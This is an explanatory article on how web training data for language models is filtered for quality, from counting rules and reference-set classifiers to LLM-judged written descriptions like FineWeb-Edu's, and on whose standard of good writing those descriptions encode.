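# Filtering web training data with one written description of quality: how the classifiers work and whose standard they apply

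## What is a quality filter, and how did quality come to be defined by a written description?

A quality filter is a program that picks which web pages a language model will learn from. Before training, developers run it over an archive of billions of pages and discard the pages it rejects, which are usually most of the archive. The filter needs a definition of a good page. Developers first supplied one as hand-written rules about the look of the text, then as collections of example texts, and more recently as a written description that another language model applies.

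Developers use the pages for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, a little over four characters of English on average. The model learns grammar, facts and phrasing from whatever text the developers give it. Nobody labels which parts of that text are good, and a thousand tokens of spam take up as much of the training as a thousand tokens of geology.

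Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. *CCNet* (2019), an early account of how to clean the archive, explains that Common Crawl samples web addresses at random and releases a new snapshot every month, with little overlap between consecutive months. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that 104 snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024 held 252.6 billion documents.

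Much of this is not useful prose. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, mentions automatically generated pages and pages of keywords meant only for search engines. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, add privacy policies that recur from site to site, stray HTML, pornography and hate speech. There is also more text than a developer can use. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Common Crawl came to nearly a trillion words, enough to train the model without repeating a passage. Training on each token takes computing time, so developers have to choose which text to use. Selecting text also improves the model. DeepMind's researchers trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte samples of their web text, taken before and after each cleaning step. Filtering with simple rules sharply improved the models' predictions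 on all three test sets, and removing duplicate pages improved them again.

Hardly anyone would defend the keyword pages. The hard part is everything between them and an encyclopedia article.

### Rules about the look of the text

The oldest filters set limits on things that a short program can count. Google researchers used such rules to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes what the rules kept and removed. They drop any line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words. They drop a whole page if it has fewer than five sentences, contains the dummy text "Lorem ipsum", or includes any word from a list of obscenities. The English part of the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 156 billion, about one in nine, remained after filtering.

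Gopher's rules are more exact. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. No more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% may end in an ellipsis. At least 80% of its words must contain a letter, and it must include at least two of eight very common English words (*the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have*, *with*), which removes pages that look like English but contain no English sentences. Other limits remove repetitive pages, such as those where more than 30% of the lines are duplicates or the most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of the characters.

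DeepMind chose rules like this partly because anyone can check them. Such rules are not always as precise as they look. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the filtering rules for RefinedWeb, another well-known collection of web text, removed lines "mainly" in capitals, but the share that counted as "mainly" was not published. Such rules also depend on how a language is written. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule about closing punctuation fails in a language that does not use it, and a rule about word length is meaningless where writers put no spaces between words.

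A larger limitation is that counting rules cannot detect what a page is about or whether it makes sense, so a tidy page of horoscopes passes as easily as one about ocean tides. Developers still use these rules as a first step. *Olmo 3* describes stripping out shop phrases such as "items in cart" and removing any page with fewer than five sentences before any subtler filtering.

### Resemblance to chosen examples

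To judge content, developers picked a body of text they trusted and kept the web pages that resembled it. An early version of this method scored pages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. *CCNet* used a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia, so a page with high perplexity was unlike Wikipedia. The method removes garbled text well enough. But fluent nonsense scores well, as Idahl and colleagues observe, and useful writing in an unusual form, such as conversation or code, scores badly. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, which is one reason DeepMind decided against ranking pages this way.

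GPT-3's filter took a different approach, which later filters adopted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it in an appendix. The filter used a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, trained on positive and negative examples. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The negative examples came from raw Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the page's vocabulary resembles that of the positive examples. This is a reference-set classifier, which defines quality by a set of examples, so nobody has to write down what the examples have in common.

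OpenAI selected pages partly at random instead of cutting off everything below a fixed score. For each page, its program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With OpenAI's setting, the chance of keeping a page with score *s* was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. That chance is 100% at a score of 1, about 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. This random selection let in only a few pages unlike anything in the trusted pile. It reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, and Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, put the share discarded at about 98.7%.

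Gao wanted to know whether such harsh filtering helps. OpenAI had released neither its data nor its model, so he rebuilt the filter with public substitutes and made six training sets of equal size, each filtered with a different severity. The mildest setting discarded 41% of pages and the harshest 93%. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested the models on 13 tasks. As the filtering became harsher, average accuracy rose and then fell. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people optimize heavily for it. In his account, resemblance to WebText correlates with quality up to a point, beyond which the filter selects for resemblance alone.

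Gao checked this by counting pages that resembled books. As the filter got stricter, the share of book-like pages stayed level until about 60% of all pages had been removed, then dropped steeply. It should have risen if the filter were finding good writing in general. Several of the 13 tasks showed no clear trend, and he tested only one kind of classifier, so the turning point will not apply to other filters. The book result is harder to dismiss, because it shows what the stricter filter was removing.

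*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of filtering the same crawl, kept this method but changed the examples. It tried a mixture like GPT-3's (Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit) and two less obvious sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions with answers, most of which language models had written. The other was a set of answers from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The project chose these two sources as its positive examples and ordinary web pages as its negative ones. It trained the classifier with fastText, a tool that classifies text by its words and short runs of words and is fast enough to run on billions of pages, and kept the top-scoring 10%. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this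 classifier, usually called the DCLM classifier, as widely used.

The DCLM classifier gives a page a high score if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. This standard for good text came from the examples used to train the classifier, so the project never had to put it into words.

### A sentence in place of examples

By then, a group at Microsoft Research had already put its view of quality into a sentence. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small model for writing Python. They had looked through the public code that other developers trained on and found much of it useless to a learner. Many files depended on other files, only set options, or hid the interesting part in undocumented functions. The group wanted code with the virtues of a good textbook.

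"Textbooks Are All You Need" filtered a collection of more than 35 million files and samples, far too many for people to grade or for a large model to read at reasonable cost. It used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 of them for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A classifier that needed much less computation then learned to predict GPT-4's ratings and scored the whole collection. Short, documented functions for measuring the distance between vectors rated high, while the set-up code of a text-editor plug-in, a long run of variable assignments, rated low. The filter kept about 6 billion of the more than 35 billion tokens.

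The method has three parts. The quality description states what counts as good training text, here in a single clause. The judging model, here GPT-4, is a language model that rates sample pages against that description. The distilled classifier is a small program that predicts how the judging model would rate pages it never read.

The filter seemed to work. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered files levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered files reached 17.68% in well under half as many training steps. HumanEval consists of the kind of short, self-contained functions that score well under the description, so the gain is weaker evidence about other kinds of programming. Others soon applied the idea to ordinary web pages, most influentially in FineWeb-Edu,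 a 2024 data set built by scoring pages for educational value. According to Idahl and colleagues, that method has been the dominant form of model-based filtering ever since.

A filter of this kind can operate just like a reference-set classifier, and both may use the same fastText program to assign scores. Their labels come from different sources, however, and that affects who can see the standard and change it. Anyone can read Microsoft's clause and see that it defines quality as usefulness to a student learning at a basic level. A critic can object that expert code will necessarily fail this standard, and a developer who agrees can change "basic" to "advanced" and run the labelling again.

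A reference set offers no such handle. To find out what GPT-3's filter rewarded, Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild it, score 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers and fit a regression to the results. Among other things, they found that using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about five percentage points. OpenAI's account of the filter does not mention pronouns. (Their main concern was which communities' writing such a filter discards.)

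When a sentence defines quality, a model has to interpret that sentence. Microsoft's request, as published, is zero-shot, meaning that it gives an instruction but no labelled examples of good and bad text. Brown and colleagues, who helped make the term standard, warned that such instructions can be unclear even to people. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may reasonably wonder what the table should include. "Educational value" is much vaguer. In practice, the standard also depends on how GPT-4 interpreted that phrase and how much of that interpretation the distilled classifier reproduced, so it can't be read from the sentence alone.

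Language models can also shape the definition of quality when a filter learns from a reference set instead of a written description. They wrote most of OpenHermes 2.5, so the DCLM classifier learned what counts as a good answer partly from model-written examples.

### How strict a filter is, and how well a model predicts

Either kind of classifier gives each page a score, and the developer chooses a threshold, the score below which a page is removed. The retention rate is the share of pages that pass, among all pages or within one group, such as pages in one dialect. Small changes in the threshold can change the retention rate a lot. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model small enough for a phone, a threshold of 1 kept 48% of the 10.09 billion words that had already passed the hand-written rules, a threshold of 2 kept 17% and a threshold of 3 kept 4%.

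No description determines which of these is right, and sometimes the choice isn't based on quality. *The Pile* (2021), an open training set whose makers rebuilt GPT-3's filter, kept about 24% of its Common Crawl pages because that setting produced the amount of text they needed.

To see what a filter has done to a model, researchers often measure how well the model predicts some text that it has not seen. The usual unit in comparisons is bits per byte. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, convert it to bits (a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three), add up the costs and divide by the length of the text in bytes:

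bits per byte = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | the text before it)

Here *B* is the number of bytes, and a byte is one character of plain English. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes makes the comparison fair between models that split text into tokens differently. Gopher's tokenizer averages 2.07 bytes of program code per token, while GPT-2's averages 2.35. Two models that predicted the same file equally well would therefore have the same loss per byte, even though their loss per token would differ by about 13%.

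The figure still depends on which text the researchers pick. Ma and colleagues measured bits per byte on programming problems and found that models trained on web pages selected by the DCLM classifier did worse than models trained on pages chosen for variety. The classifier had let through too little text about code.

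## How does one description sort billions of web pages?

A single snapshot of the web has too many pages for a large language model to grade affordably. Common Crawl's April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages, according to Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu from the archive. So the judging model rates only a sample of pages, and the distilled classifier trained on those ratings scores the whole crawl. Developers then discard low-scoring pages or give high-scoring pages more weight in training. Each step involves choices that affect which pages are kept, and many of those choices have nothing to do with the wording of the description.

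### One pipeline, start to finish

*Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (Kong, Gunter and Pang, 2024), a paper from Apple, describes the whole procedure for general web text. The researchers started with 878 billion tokens from five Common Crawl snapshots, taken from a dataset whose makers had already removed duplicates and filtered the text by perplexity and by resemblance to Wikipedia.

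Their quality description was a single yes-or-no question, which asked whether a text was educational and engaging for a college student. They sampled 2 million documents and gave the middle 1,500 tokens of each to Llama-2-chat 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. A long page's label might therefore reflect neither its opening nor its conclusion. Llama answered yes for about a quarter of the sample.

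Next they took a much smaller language model and added a final layer that turns its internal representation of a page into a score between 0 and 1:

*q*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h*(*x*) + *b*))

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers the small model uses to represent page *x*, *w* is a list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the model until *q* is near 1 for pages Llama approved and near 0 for pages it rejected. Llama only approved or rejected each page, but the classifier gives graded scores, which can rank pages that Llama never compared.

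To see how well the small model had copied the large one, Kong and colleagues tested it on labelled pages that they had held back. Two figures matter in such a test. Recall is the share of the judge-approved pages that the classifier passes. Precision is the share of the pages passed by the classifier that the judge had approved. The usual summary is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

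A classifier that matched the judging model perfectly would have an F1 of 1. Scores rose with size, from 0.78 at 85 million parameters to 0.81 at 302 million and 0.84 at one billion, but larger classifiers take more compute to run. F1 measures only agreement with the judging model, so a classifier that accurately reproduced bad judgements would score just as well.

The Apple group then set the threshold so that about 25% of the corpus passed, because Llama had approved about that share of the sample. They also tried keeping 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, but 25% gave the best results in their training tests. They recommend using the judging model's approval rate as a rule of thumb, though they add that the best share may differ for other collections.

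The method works only if the judging model can tell pages apart. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat answered yes for about 98% of the sample, which left a classifier little to learn from. The smaller model did better when the group added five example pages to the prompt, along with the larger model's answers, but the prompt was then no longer zero-shot.

### A yes, a probability or a number

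A plain yes or no loses information. A page that the judging model almost rejected gets the same label as one that it approved with near certainty. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, recover the difference with a method named Ask-LLM. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ask-LLM puts the page into a prompt that asks whether the text would be useful for pretraining, and takes the probability of "yes" as the page's score:

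score(*x*) = P("yes" | prompt with *x*) = e^*z*(yes) / Σ e^*z*(*t*)

In this formula, *z*(*t*) is the raw value the model computes for token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A page with a score of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6, even though the model would probably have answered yes to both. The developers then sort the pages by score and keep as many of the top pages as they want.

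Ask-LLM has no distilled classifier, so the judging model reads every page. This was feasible because the dataset, C4, is small by current standards (184 billion tokens by the paper's count) and the judging models were fairly small, the largest with about 11 billion parameters.

In the experience of Sachdeva and colleagues, numerical ratings, such as marks out of five, were poorly calibrated unless the prompt gave detailed criteria for each case. Borderline pages got noisy ratings, and ratings overall bunched in ways that made selection hard. The researchers did not test this systematically, so it is practitioners' advice more than a finding.

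FineWeb-Edu uses numerical scores anyway, and its prompt includes something close to those criteria. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tried several formats and settled on an additive one, in which the judging model goes through a list of requirements and adds a point for each one the page meets. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a later Meta model, rated 460,000 pages this way from 0 to 5, all from a single snapshot from early 2024. The classifier then scored 96 snapshots, some a decade older, so it had to apply what it had learned from recent pages to older ones.

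The classifier is simpler than Apple's. An embedding model, which converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processes each page. A linear regression then predicts the rating from that list:

*ŝ*(*x*) = *w*·*e*(*x*) + *b*

Here *e*(*x*) is the page's embedding. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the squared differences between *ŝ* and Llama's ratings on 410,000 of the labelled pages. The embedding model stays frozen, so the regression cannot use any differences between pages that the embeddings fail to record.

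Penedo and colleagues rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough to pass. They chose this cut-off after comparing how test models did on different kinds of benchmark. The classifier's F1 at that cut-off was 82% on the 50,000 labelled pages they had held back. The filter reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, a little under 9%.

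### Why the judging model cannot read everything

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives the clearest figures on how much computing the labelling takes. It describes the company Essential AI's collection of 23.6 billion web documents, each labelled in twelve categories, such as subject, type of page, reasoning depth and technical correctness. Labelling them all took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 high-end AMD chips.

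That was the computing time for the smaller of two models. The company had first used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a judging model with 32 billion parameters, to label 104.6 million documents. It then trained a classifier with half a billion parameters on a sample of those labels and used it to label the rest. In speed tests, the judging model handled 1.40 documents per second on each chip and the classifier 70.28. The judging model would therefore need about 4.7 million GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion documents, or just over a year on the same 512 chips.

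The smaller model size accounts for only part of that fiftyfold difference. With the original instructions and answer format, the half-billion-parameter model was only 3.6 times as fast as the judging model. Cutting its average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and leaving out the instructions, which it no longer needed after training, made it 1.4 times faster still. A version that outputs labels directly, without writing any text, processed 189 documents per second.

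A quality filter needs only one number per page, so it can use that faster method. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Some developers use even less compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on language models for phones and other small devices, describes a filter that uses fastText, the word-counting classifier behind DCLM, because classifiers made from language models take significantly more compute to run.

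Labelling the sample took far less compute than scoring the full collection. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that a 72-billion-parameter model, close in size to FineWeb-Edu's judge, processed 0.62 documents per second per chip. At that speed, labelling 460,000 pages would take about 200 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because the chips and prompts differ, but the comparison holds even if it is off by a factor of five.

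Ask-LLM uses a language model to score pages directly, without a distilled classifier. Sachdeva and colleagues compared the compute needed to score C4 with the compute needed to train an 800-million-parameter model on it. Scoring took about 42% as much compute as training with their second-largest T5 judge, and twice as much with the largest. They conservatively estimated that training on the selected pages shortened the run by 44%. With the second-largest judge, scoring and the shortened run together therefore took about 98% of the compute of ordinary training, which saves almost nothing on the first model. The group argues that developers can reuse the scores because they train many models on the same collection. That is true of large laboratories, but less so of someone who trains one model.

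### Choosing which pages to label

If judgements are expensive, it makes sense to collect them for the pages that will improve the classifier most. Zhang, Luo and colleagues built SIEVE to do this (*GPT-4o as the Gold Standard*, 2024). They worked with OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's WebText. It contains about 13.5 million snippets of 1,024 tokens, and sending all of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o would have cost about $67,000.

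Labelling a random sample wastes many judgements when few pages fit the description. If one page in fifty fits, a thousand random pages will include about twenty good ones, and most of the other 980 will be obvious rejects. A standard remedy is to label the pages that the classifier scores near 0.5, where its prediction is least certain. But a classifier trained mostly on rejects tends to give every page a low score, and the pages near 0.5 may still be mostly rejects.

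SIEVE looks instead for the score that best separates the two groups:

*s*\* = the *s* that minimizes Σ(1 − *η*ⱼ) over pages with *f*(*x*ⱼ) ≤ *s*, plus Σ*η*ⱼ over pages with *f*(*x*ⱼ) > *s*

The classifier's score for page *j* is *f*(*x*ⱼ), and *η*ⱼ is the probability that GPT-4o would reject the page. The first sum is the expected number of good pages below the cutoff, and the second is the expected number of bad pages above it. Near *s*\*, GPT-4o is about as likely to accept a page as to reject it.

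Nobody knows the *η* values in advance, so SIEVE closes in on *s*\* by trial:

1. GPT-4o labels a random batch of snippets, and the classifier trains on them.
2. New snippets arrive one at a time. SIEVE keeps a range of scores that very probably contains *s*\*, starting with everything from 0 to 1, and asks GPT-4o only about snippets whose scores are inside it.
3. After 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on snippets, SIEVE re-estimates the range, which shrinks as evidence builds up.
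4. Once it has a full batch of new labels, it retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and starts again with a wide range.

For topic filters, such as those for climate and politics, this method needed between a third and a sixth as many queries as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The group's general quality filter used 60,000 queries and cost $470, under 1% of the cost of judging every page.

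The quality classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on pages that should pass with the rate on pages that should fail, so a classifier cannot score well by rejecting everything. When Zhang and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4o twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, its second set of answers matched the first with a balanced accuracy of only 88.2%, so the classifier came close to the limit set by GPT-4o's inconsistency. The group also had 13 people vote on each of 100 snippets on which GPT-4o and the classifier disagreed. The majority sided with the classifier 53% of the time, which in a sample of 100 is too close to an even split to show a preference.

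How much SIEVE saves depends on the size of the collection. About $300 of the $470 went to queries, and the rest to training the classifier and running it over 9 billion tokens. A much larger collection can use the same number of queries, but the cost of running the classifier grows with every page, and FineWeb is more than 1,600 times as large as OpenWebText. At that scale, making fewer queries would hardly change the total cost. The savings matter more when the judging model is more expensive, as the group points out, or when a developer wants dozens of different filters.

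Because selective labelling does not choose pages at random, the approval rate among the labelled pages does not estimate the rate for the whole collection. A developer who wants to set the threshold by Apple's rule of thumb has to label a separate random sample.

### Judging groups of pages

*TBDFiltering*, by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026), does not use a distilled classifier. If pages with similar embeddings tend to get similar ratings, a developer can rate a few pages from each group of similar pages and apply the result to the whole group.

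The team first split any document longer than 2,048 tokens into chunks and computed an embedding of 768 numbers for each chunk. It then built a tree of clusters by merging every cluster with its nearest neighbour in each round, so the size of the smallest cluster at least doubled each time. Five rounds produced six levels, from single chunks to very broad groups.

The algorithm starts at the top of the tree. It draws up to 100 chunks from a cluster, has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate them from 0 to 5, and divides the average by 5. It keeps the whole cluster if the result is at or above an upper limit, and discards it if the result is at or below a lower limit. Anything in between is a mixture, so the algorithm moves down to the smaller clusters inside it and repeats the test. For example, it would probably split a cluster that combined chemistry lessons with adverts for cleaning products,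 and could then judge each part separately.

With a general-purpose description, the team kept clusters that averaged at least 3 out of 5, but with FineWeb-Edu's description the limit was 1. The ratings were distributed very differently under the two descriptions, and the team picked the limits by looking at histograms. For the training experiments, it then took the highest-scoring documents until it had 172 billion tokens.

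Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *K* be the number of clusters that finally get a verdict, *N* the number of chunks judged in each one, *α* the lower limit and 1 − *β* the upper one. With probability at least 1 − *δ*:

average quality of what the filter keeps ≥ (1 − *β*) − √(ln(1.3*K*/*δ*) / *N*)

average quality of what it discards ≤ *α* + √(ln(1.3*K*/*δ*) / *N*)

The algorithm makes at most 2*KN* judgements. This limit depends on how many clusters the data needs, not directly on the number of pages. If the web divided into a few thousand groups of uniform quality, a few hundred thousand judgements would be enough.

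The guarantee is weak with the team's settings. With *N* = 100, a thousand final clusters and *δ* = 5%, the square root is about 0.32. The upper limit for FineWeb-Edu's description was 0.2, so the formula guarantees only that the average quality of the kept pages is above a negative number. The team actually used a less cautious statistical interval, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. The most relevant experiment measured how much ratings varied within a cluster. They varied less than in a random sample of pages at every level of the tree, and tended to vary less in smaller clusters.

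The algorithm judged fewer than 10% of the chunks, but that is still far more judgements than training a classifier requires. The team's version of FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, and a tenth of that would be nearly 600 million judgements, while FineWeb-Edu used 460,000. The advantage is that the tree does not depend on how well a small model has learned to imitate a large one. Test models trained on the tree's selection did as well as or better than those trained on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selection, but the team calls the comparison inconclusive because the two filters also used different judging models.

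### What the errors add up to

A mostly accurate classifier can still let in a lot of unwanted text because unwanted pages are so common. The following numbers illustrate this and do not come from a real filter.

Suppose 100,000 of 1,000,000 pages fit the description, and the classifier keeps 80% of those and 5% of the other 900,000. It then keeps 80,000 pages that fit and 45,000 that do not, so 36% of the 125,000 pages it keeps do not fit. It also discards 20,000 pages that do fit.

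Moving the threshold improves one of these figures and worsens the other. The strict and loose rows below show how the same classifier would perform if the scores of fitting and non-fitting pages followed two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Fitting pages caught | Other pages passed | Pages kept | Share of kept pages that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 56,000 (56%) | 9,000 (1%) | 65,000 | 14% |
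| Middle | 80,000 (80%) | 45,000 (5%) | 125,000 | 36% |
| Loose | 93,000 (93%) | 135,000 (15%) | 228,000 | 59% |

The strict setting produces much cleaner text but loses 44,000 of the 100,000 good pages. The loose setting loses only 7,000, but most of what it keeps is text the description was meant to exclude. Only a better classifier can keep more of the good pages and also produce cleaner text.

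The result also depends on how common good pages are to begin with. If *π* is the share of pages that fit, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly passes, then:

share of kept pages that do not fit = (1 − *π*)*f* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 5%, as in the middle row, 16% of the selected pages would be misfits if 25% of the collection fit, and 75% would be misfits if only 2% fit. So a filter that works well on text that, like Apple's, has already been through several rounds of cleaning may do much worse on a raw crawl. F1 scores also fall as fitting pages become rarer. This imaginary classifier has an F1 of 0.82 when 25% of pages fit and 0.71 when 10% do. Comparing the F1 scores of filters tested on different collections is therefore a poor way to tell which one is better.

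*Essential-Web v1.0* reports an example of the same trade-off. The company trained a fastText classifier to find mathematics, using example texts and no written description, and checked how many pages from 42 trusted mathematics sites it would catch. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share of those pages it caught from 74.6% to 98.5%, but raised the share of all pages it kept from 3.8% to 47.9%. The judging model's own subject label caught 98.0% of the trusted pages while keeping about 0.5% of all pages. By that label, roughly 99 of every 100 pages the classifier kept at the lower threshold were about something other than mathematics.

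Running several filters in a row also compounds the loss of good pages. If each of three filters keeps 80% of the good pages, and their mistakes are independent, only 51% get through all three. Kong and colleagues describe document selection as a "difficult recall problem" for this reason, and argue for as few stages as possible. But adding a stage can save compute. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest using a filter that needs little compute to remove some pages before a model that needs more compute judges the rest, though the better model can't recover pages that the first filter wrongly removes.

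Instead of applying a strict threshold, a developer can use the scores as sampling weights, so that low-scoring pages appear in training less often but are not excluded. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, Google used a variant of Ask-LLM in this way for its Gemma 3 models, to make low-quality text rarer in training. GPT-3's random selection rule had a similar effect. In the middle row of the table, the rejected pages include 20,000 that fit the description and 855,000 that do not. Readmitting rejected pages at random would bring in about 43 pages that do not fit for each one that does, so the weights have to fall steeply as the scores drop.

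## What do the descriptions count as good writing?

A page fits or fails to fit a description that may be very short. Apple's is one question. Ask-LLM's is a question with a one-sentence definition attached, and FineWeb-Edu's, the longest of the three, is about 350 words. As Kong and colleagues point out, the prompt "explicitly defines the selection criteria", so this is where a developer has to commit to a view of what text is for. (STEM, in Apple's question, means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

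| | Apple (Kong and colleagues) | FineWeb-Edu (Penedo and colleagues) | Ask-LLM (Sachdeva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | "educational and engaging for a college student studying a STEM subject or the humanities" | "useful in an educational setting for teaching from primary school to grade school levels" | "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model" |
| Imagined reader | A college student | A young child in class, and the teacher | A language model |
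| What earns credit | Teaching something and holding attention | School subjects, coherence, a clear and consistent style, exercises with solutions | Good formatting and "usable knowledge of the world" |
| What costs credit | Nothing named | Adverts, disorder, ideas "too advanced for grade school students" | "harmful, racist, sexist, etc. content" |
| What it leaves out | Accuracy, harm, prose style | Accuracy, harm, enjoyment | Any human reader, prose style, accuracy (unless "knowledge" implies it) |

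Meta has not published the equivalent wording for Llama 3. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that Meta used Llama-2-chat to score pages and trained a classifier on the scores. Penedo and colleagues describe the technique behind Llama 3's data as one for finding educational content, but they say that very little is known about how Meta made that data. The missing wording matters for FineWeb-Edu too, because its judging model, a version of Llama 3, learned what "educational" means partly from web text that Meta selected using those unpublished requirements.

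*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a newer description with a broader aim. It gives a language model a written specification of "useful training data", and the model either turns a page's raw HTML into training text or discards the page. The abstract does not quote the specification, so readers have to look for the wording in Liang's released code. On the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's. That suggests a much more permissive standard, though some of the difference may come from how the two methods extract text.

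### The reader is a student

The student first appeared in phi-1's description, which covered only basic coding. Kong and colleagues name phi-1 as their inspiration and extend the idea to the whole web. They justify this briefly, saying that a concise prompt about general educational value "works well" if "high quality" is defined broadly. They leave prompts for particular subjects to future work.

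They also tried two rewordings, in which they asked whether the text would help a student "who is struggling with their course" and whether it would be educational and help a student understand course material. The group calls the three versions semantically similar, which is not quite right, because only the original contains "engaging". A struggling student also needs plainer text than a curious one, so a study guide to *Middlemarch* would pass the "struggling" version more easily than the novel itself.

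The difference in wording hardly affected benchmark scores. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, billion-parameter models trained on the three selections averaged 51.4, 51.3 and 51.0 on nine benchmarks, compared with 48.6 without selection. We can't tell from these averages whether the three selections contained the same pages.

All three versions also limit the student to STEM or the humanities. A strict reading excludes law, business, nursing and every trade that people learn outside a university. A judging model would probably still accept a good explanation of depreciation, but only by applying the description loosely.

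The student in FineWeb-Edu's description is a child because Penedo and colleagues worried that the judging model would favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. They therefore told it to concentrate on school-level knowledge. Nothing in their account suggests that they think children's textbooks are the best prose on the web, but the instruction is part of the description, and Llama applied it to every page it rated.

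The paper says that the prompt focuses on grade school and middle school, but the prompt never mentions middle school. It says "from primary school to grade school levels", which in American English are two names for much the same years. The prompt also uses "education", or a word built on it, thirteen times without defining it, so which topics count as educational depends on what the judging model treats as a school subject.

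The second point goes to a page that "does not align closely with educational standards" and may have an "incoherent writing style", but the third requires coherence. No page can fit both descriptions, so a judge that strictly added the points could never award five. Presumably Llama treats the list as a scale, with each description applying to a better page than the one before.

On that reading, the third rung matters most, because the filter's cut-off is 3. That rung describes a coherent page that introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and it allows some extraneous material and even concepts too complex for grade school. The fourth rung's exercises and the fifth's "profound and thorough insights" affect the scores that the classifier learns from, but a page can pass the filter without them. So the working standard is roughly coherent material on a school subject, which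 is less childish than the prompt's opening suggests.

The standard is still about instruction. Even the first point requires "basic information relevant to educational topics". A page gets no points for amusing, consoling or persuading readers, however well it does so.

### Clear, correct and decent

None of the three prompts asks whether the text is true.

FineWeb-Edu's prompt comes closest to treating good style and good thinking as inseparable in its criterion for the fifth point, which lists detailed reasoning, an easy style and deep insight together. As the sentence is written, it is the writing style that "offers profound and thorough insights", which is surely a slip, but a revealing one. A fluent page can be coherent, focused and pitched at the right age while wrongly explaining that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the Sun, and an electrician's answer on a forum can be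 correct but misspelt.

The prompt leaves it to the judging model whether to mark down the page about summer. A capable model may do so, since a false lesson can reasonably be considered uneducational. There is also some evidence that classifiers later in the pipeline can reward style rather than substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough for it to pass.

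Ask-LLM's prompt adds a moral condition to the definition of "informative". Under this definition, a text should be well formatted, should contain "some" usable knowledge, and must "strictly NOT" have harmful, racist or sexist content. Only the last condition is absolute. In ordinary English, though, offensive text can be very informative. Historians learn from propaganda, and a model probably has to be trained on some abusive text to recognise abuse.

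There are good reasons to keep hateful text out of a training set, but a lack of information isn't one of them. Sachdeva and colleagues say they designed Ask-LLM to correct three failings of perplexity filters, none of which concerns harm: the filters choose text that lacks context, choose repetitive nonsense, and reject niche subjects such as an art installation in Manchester.

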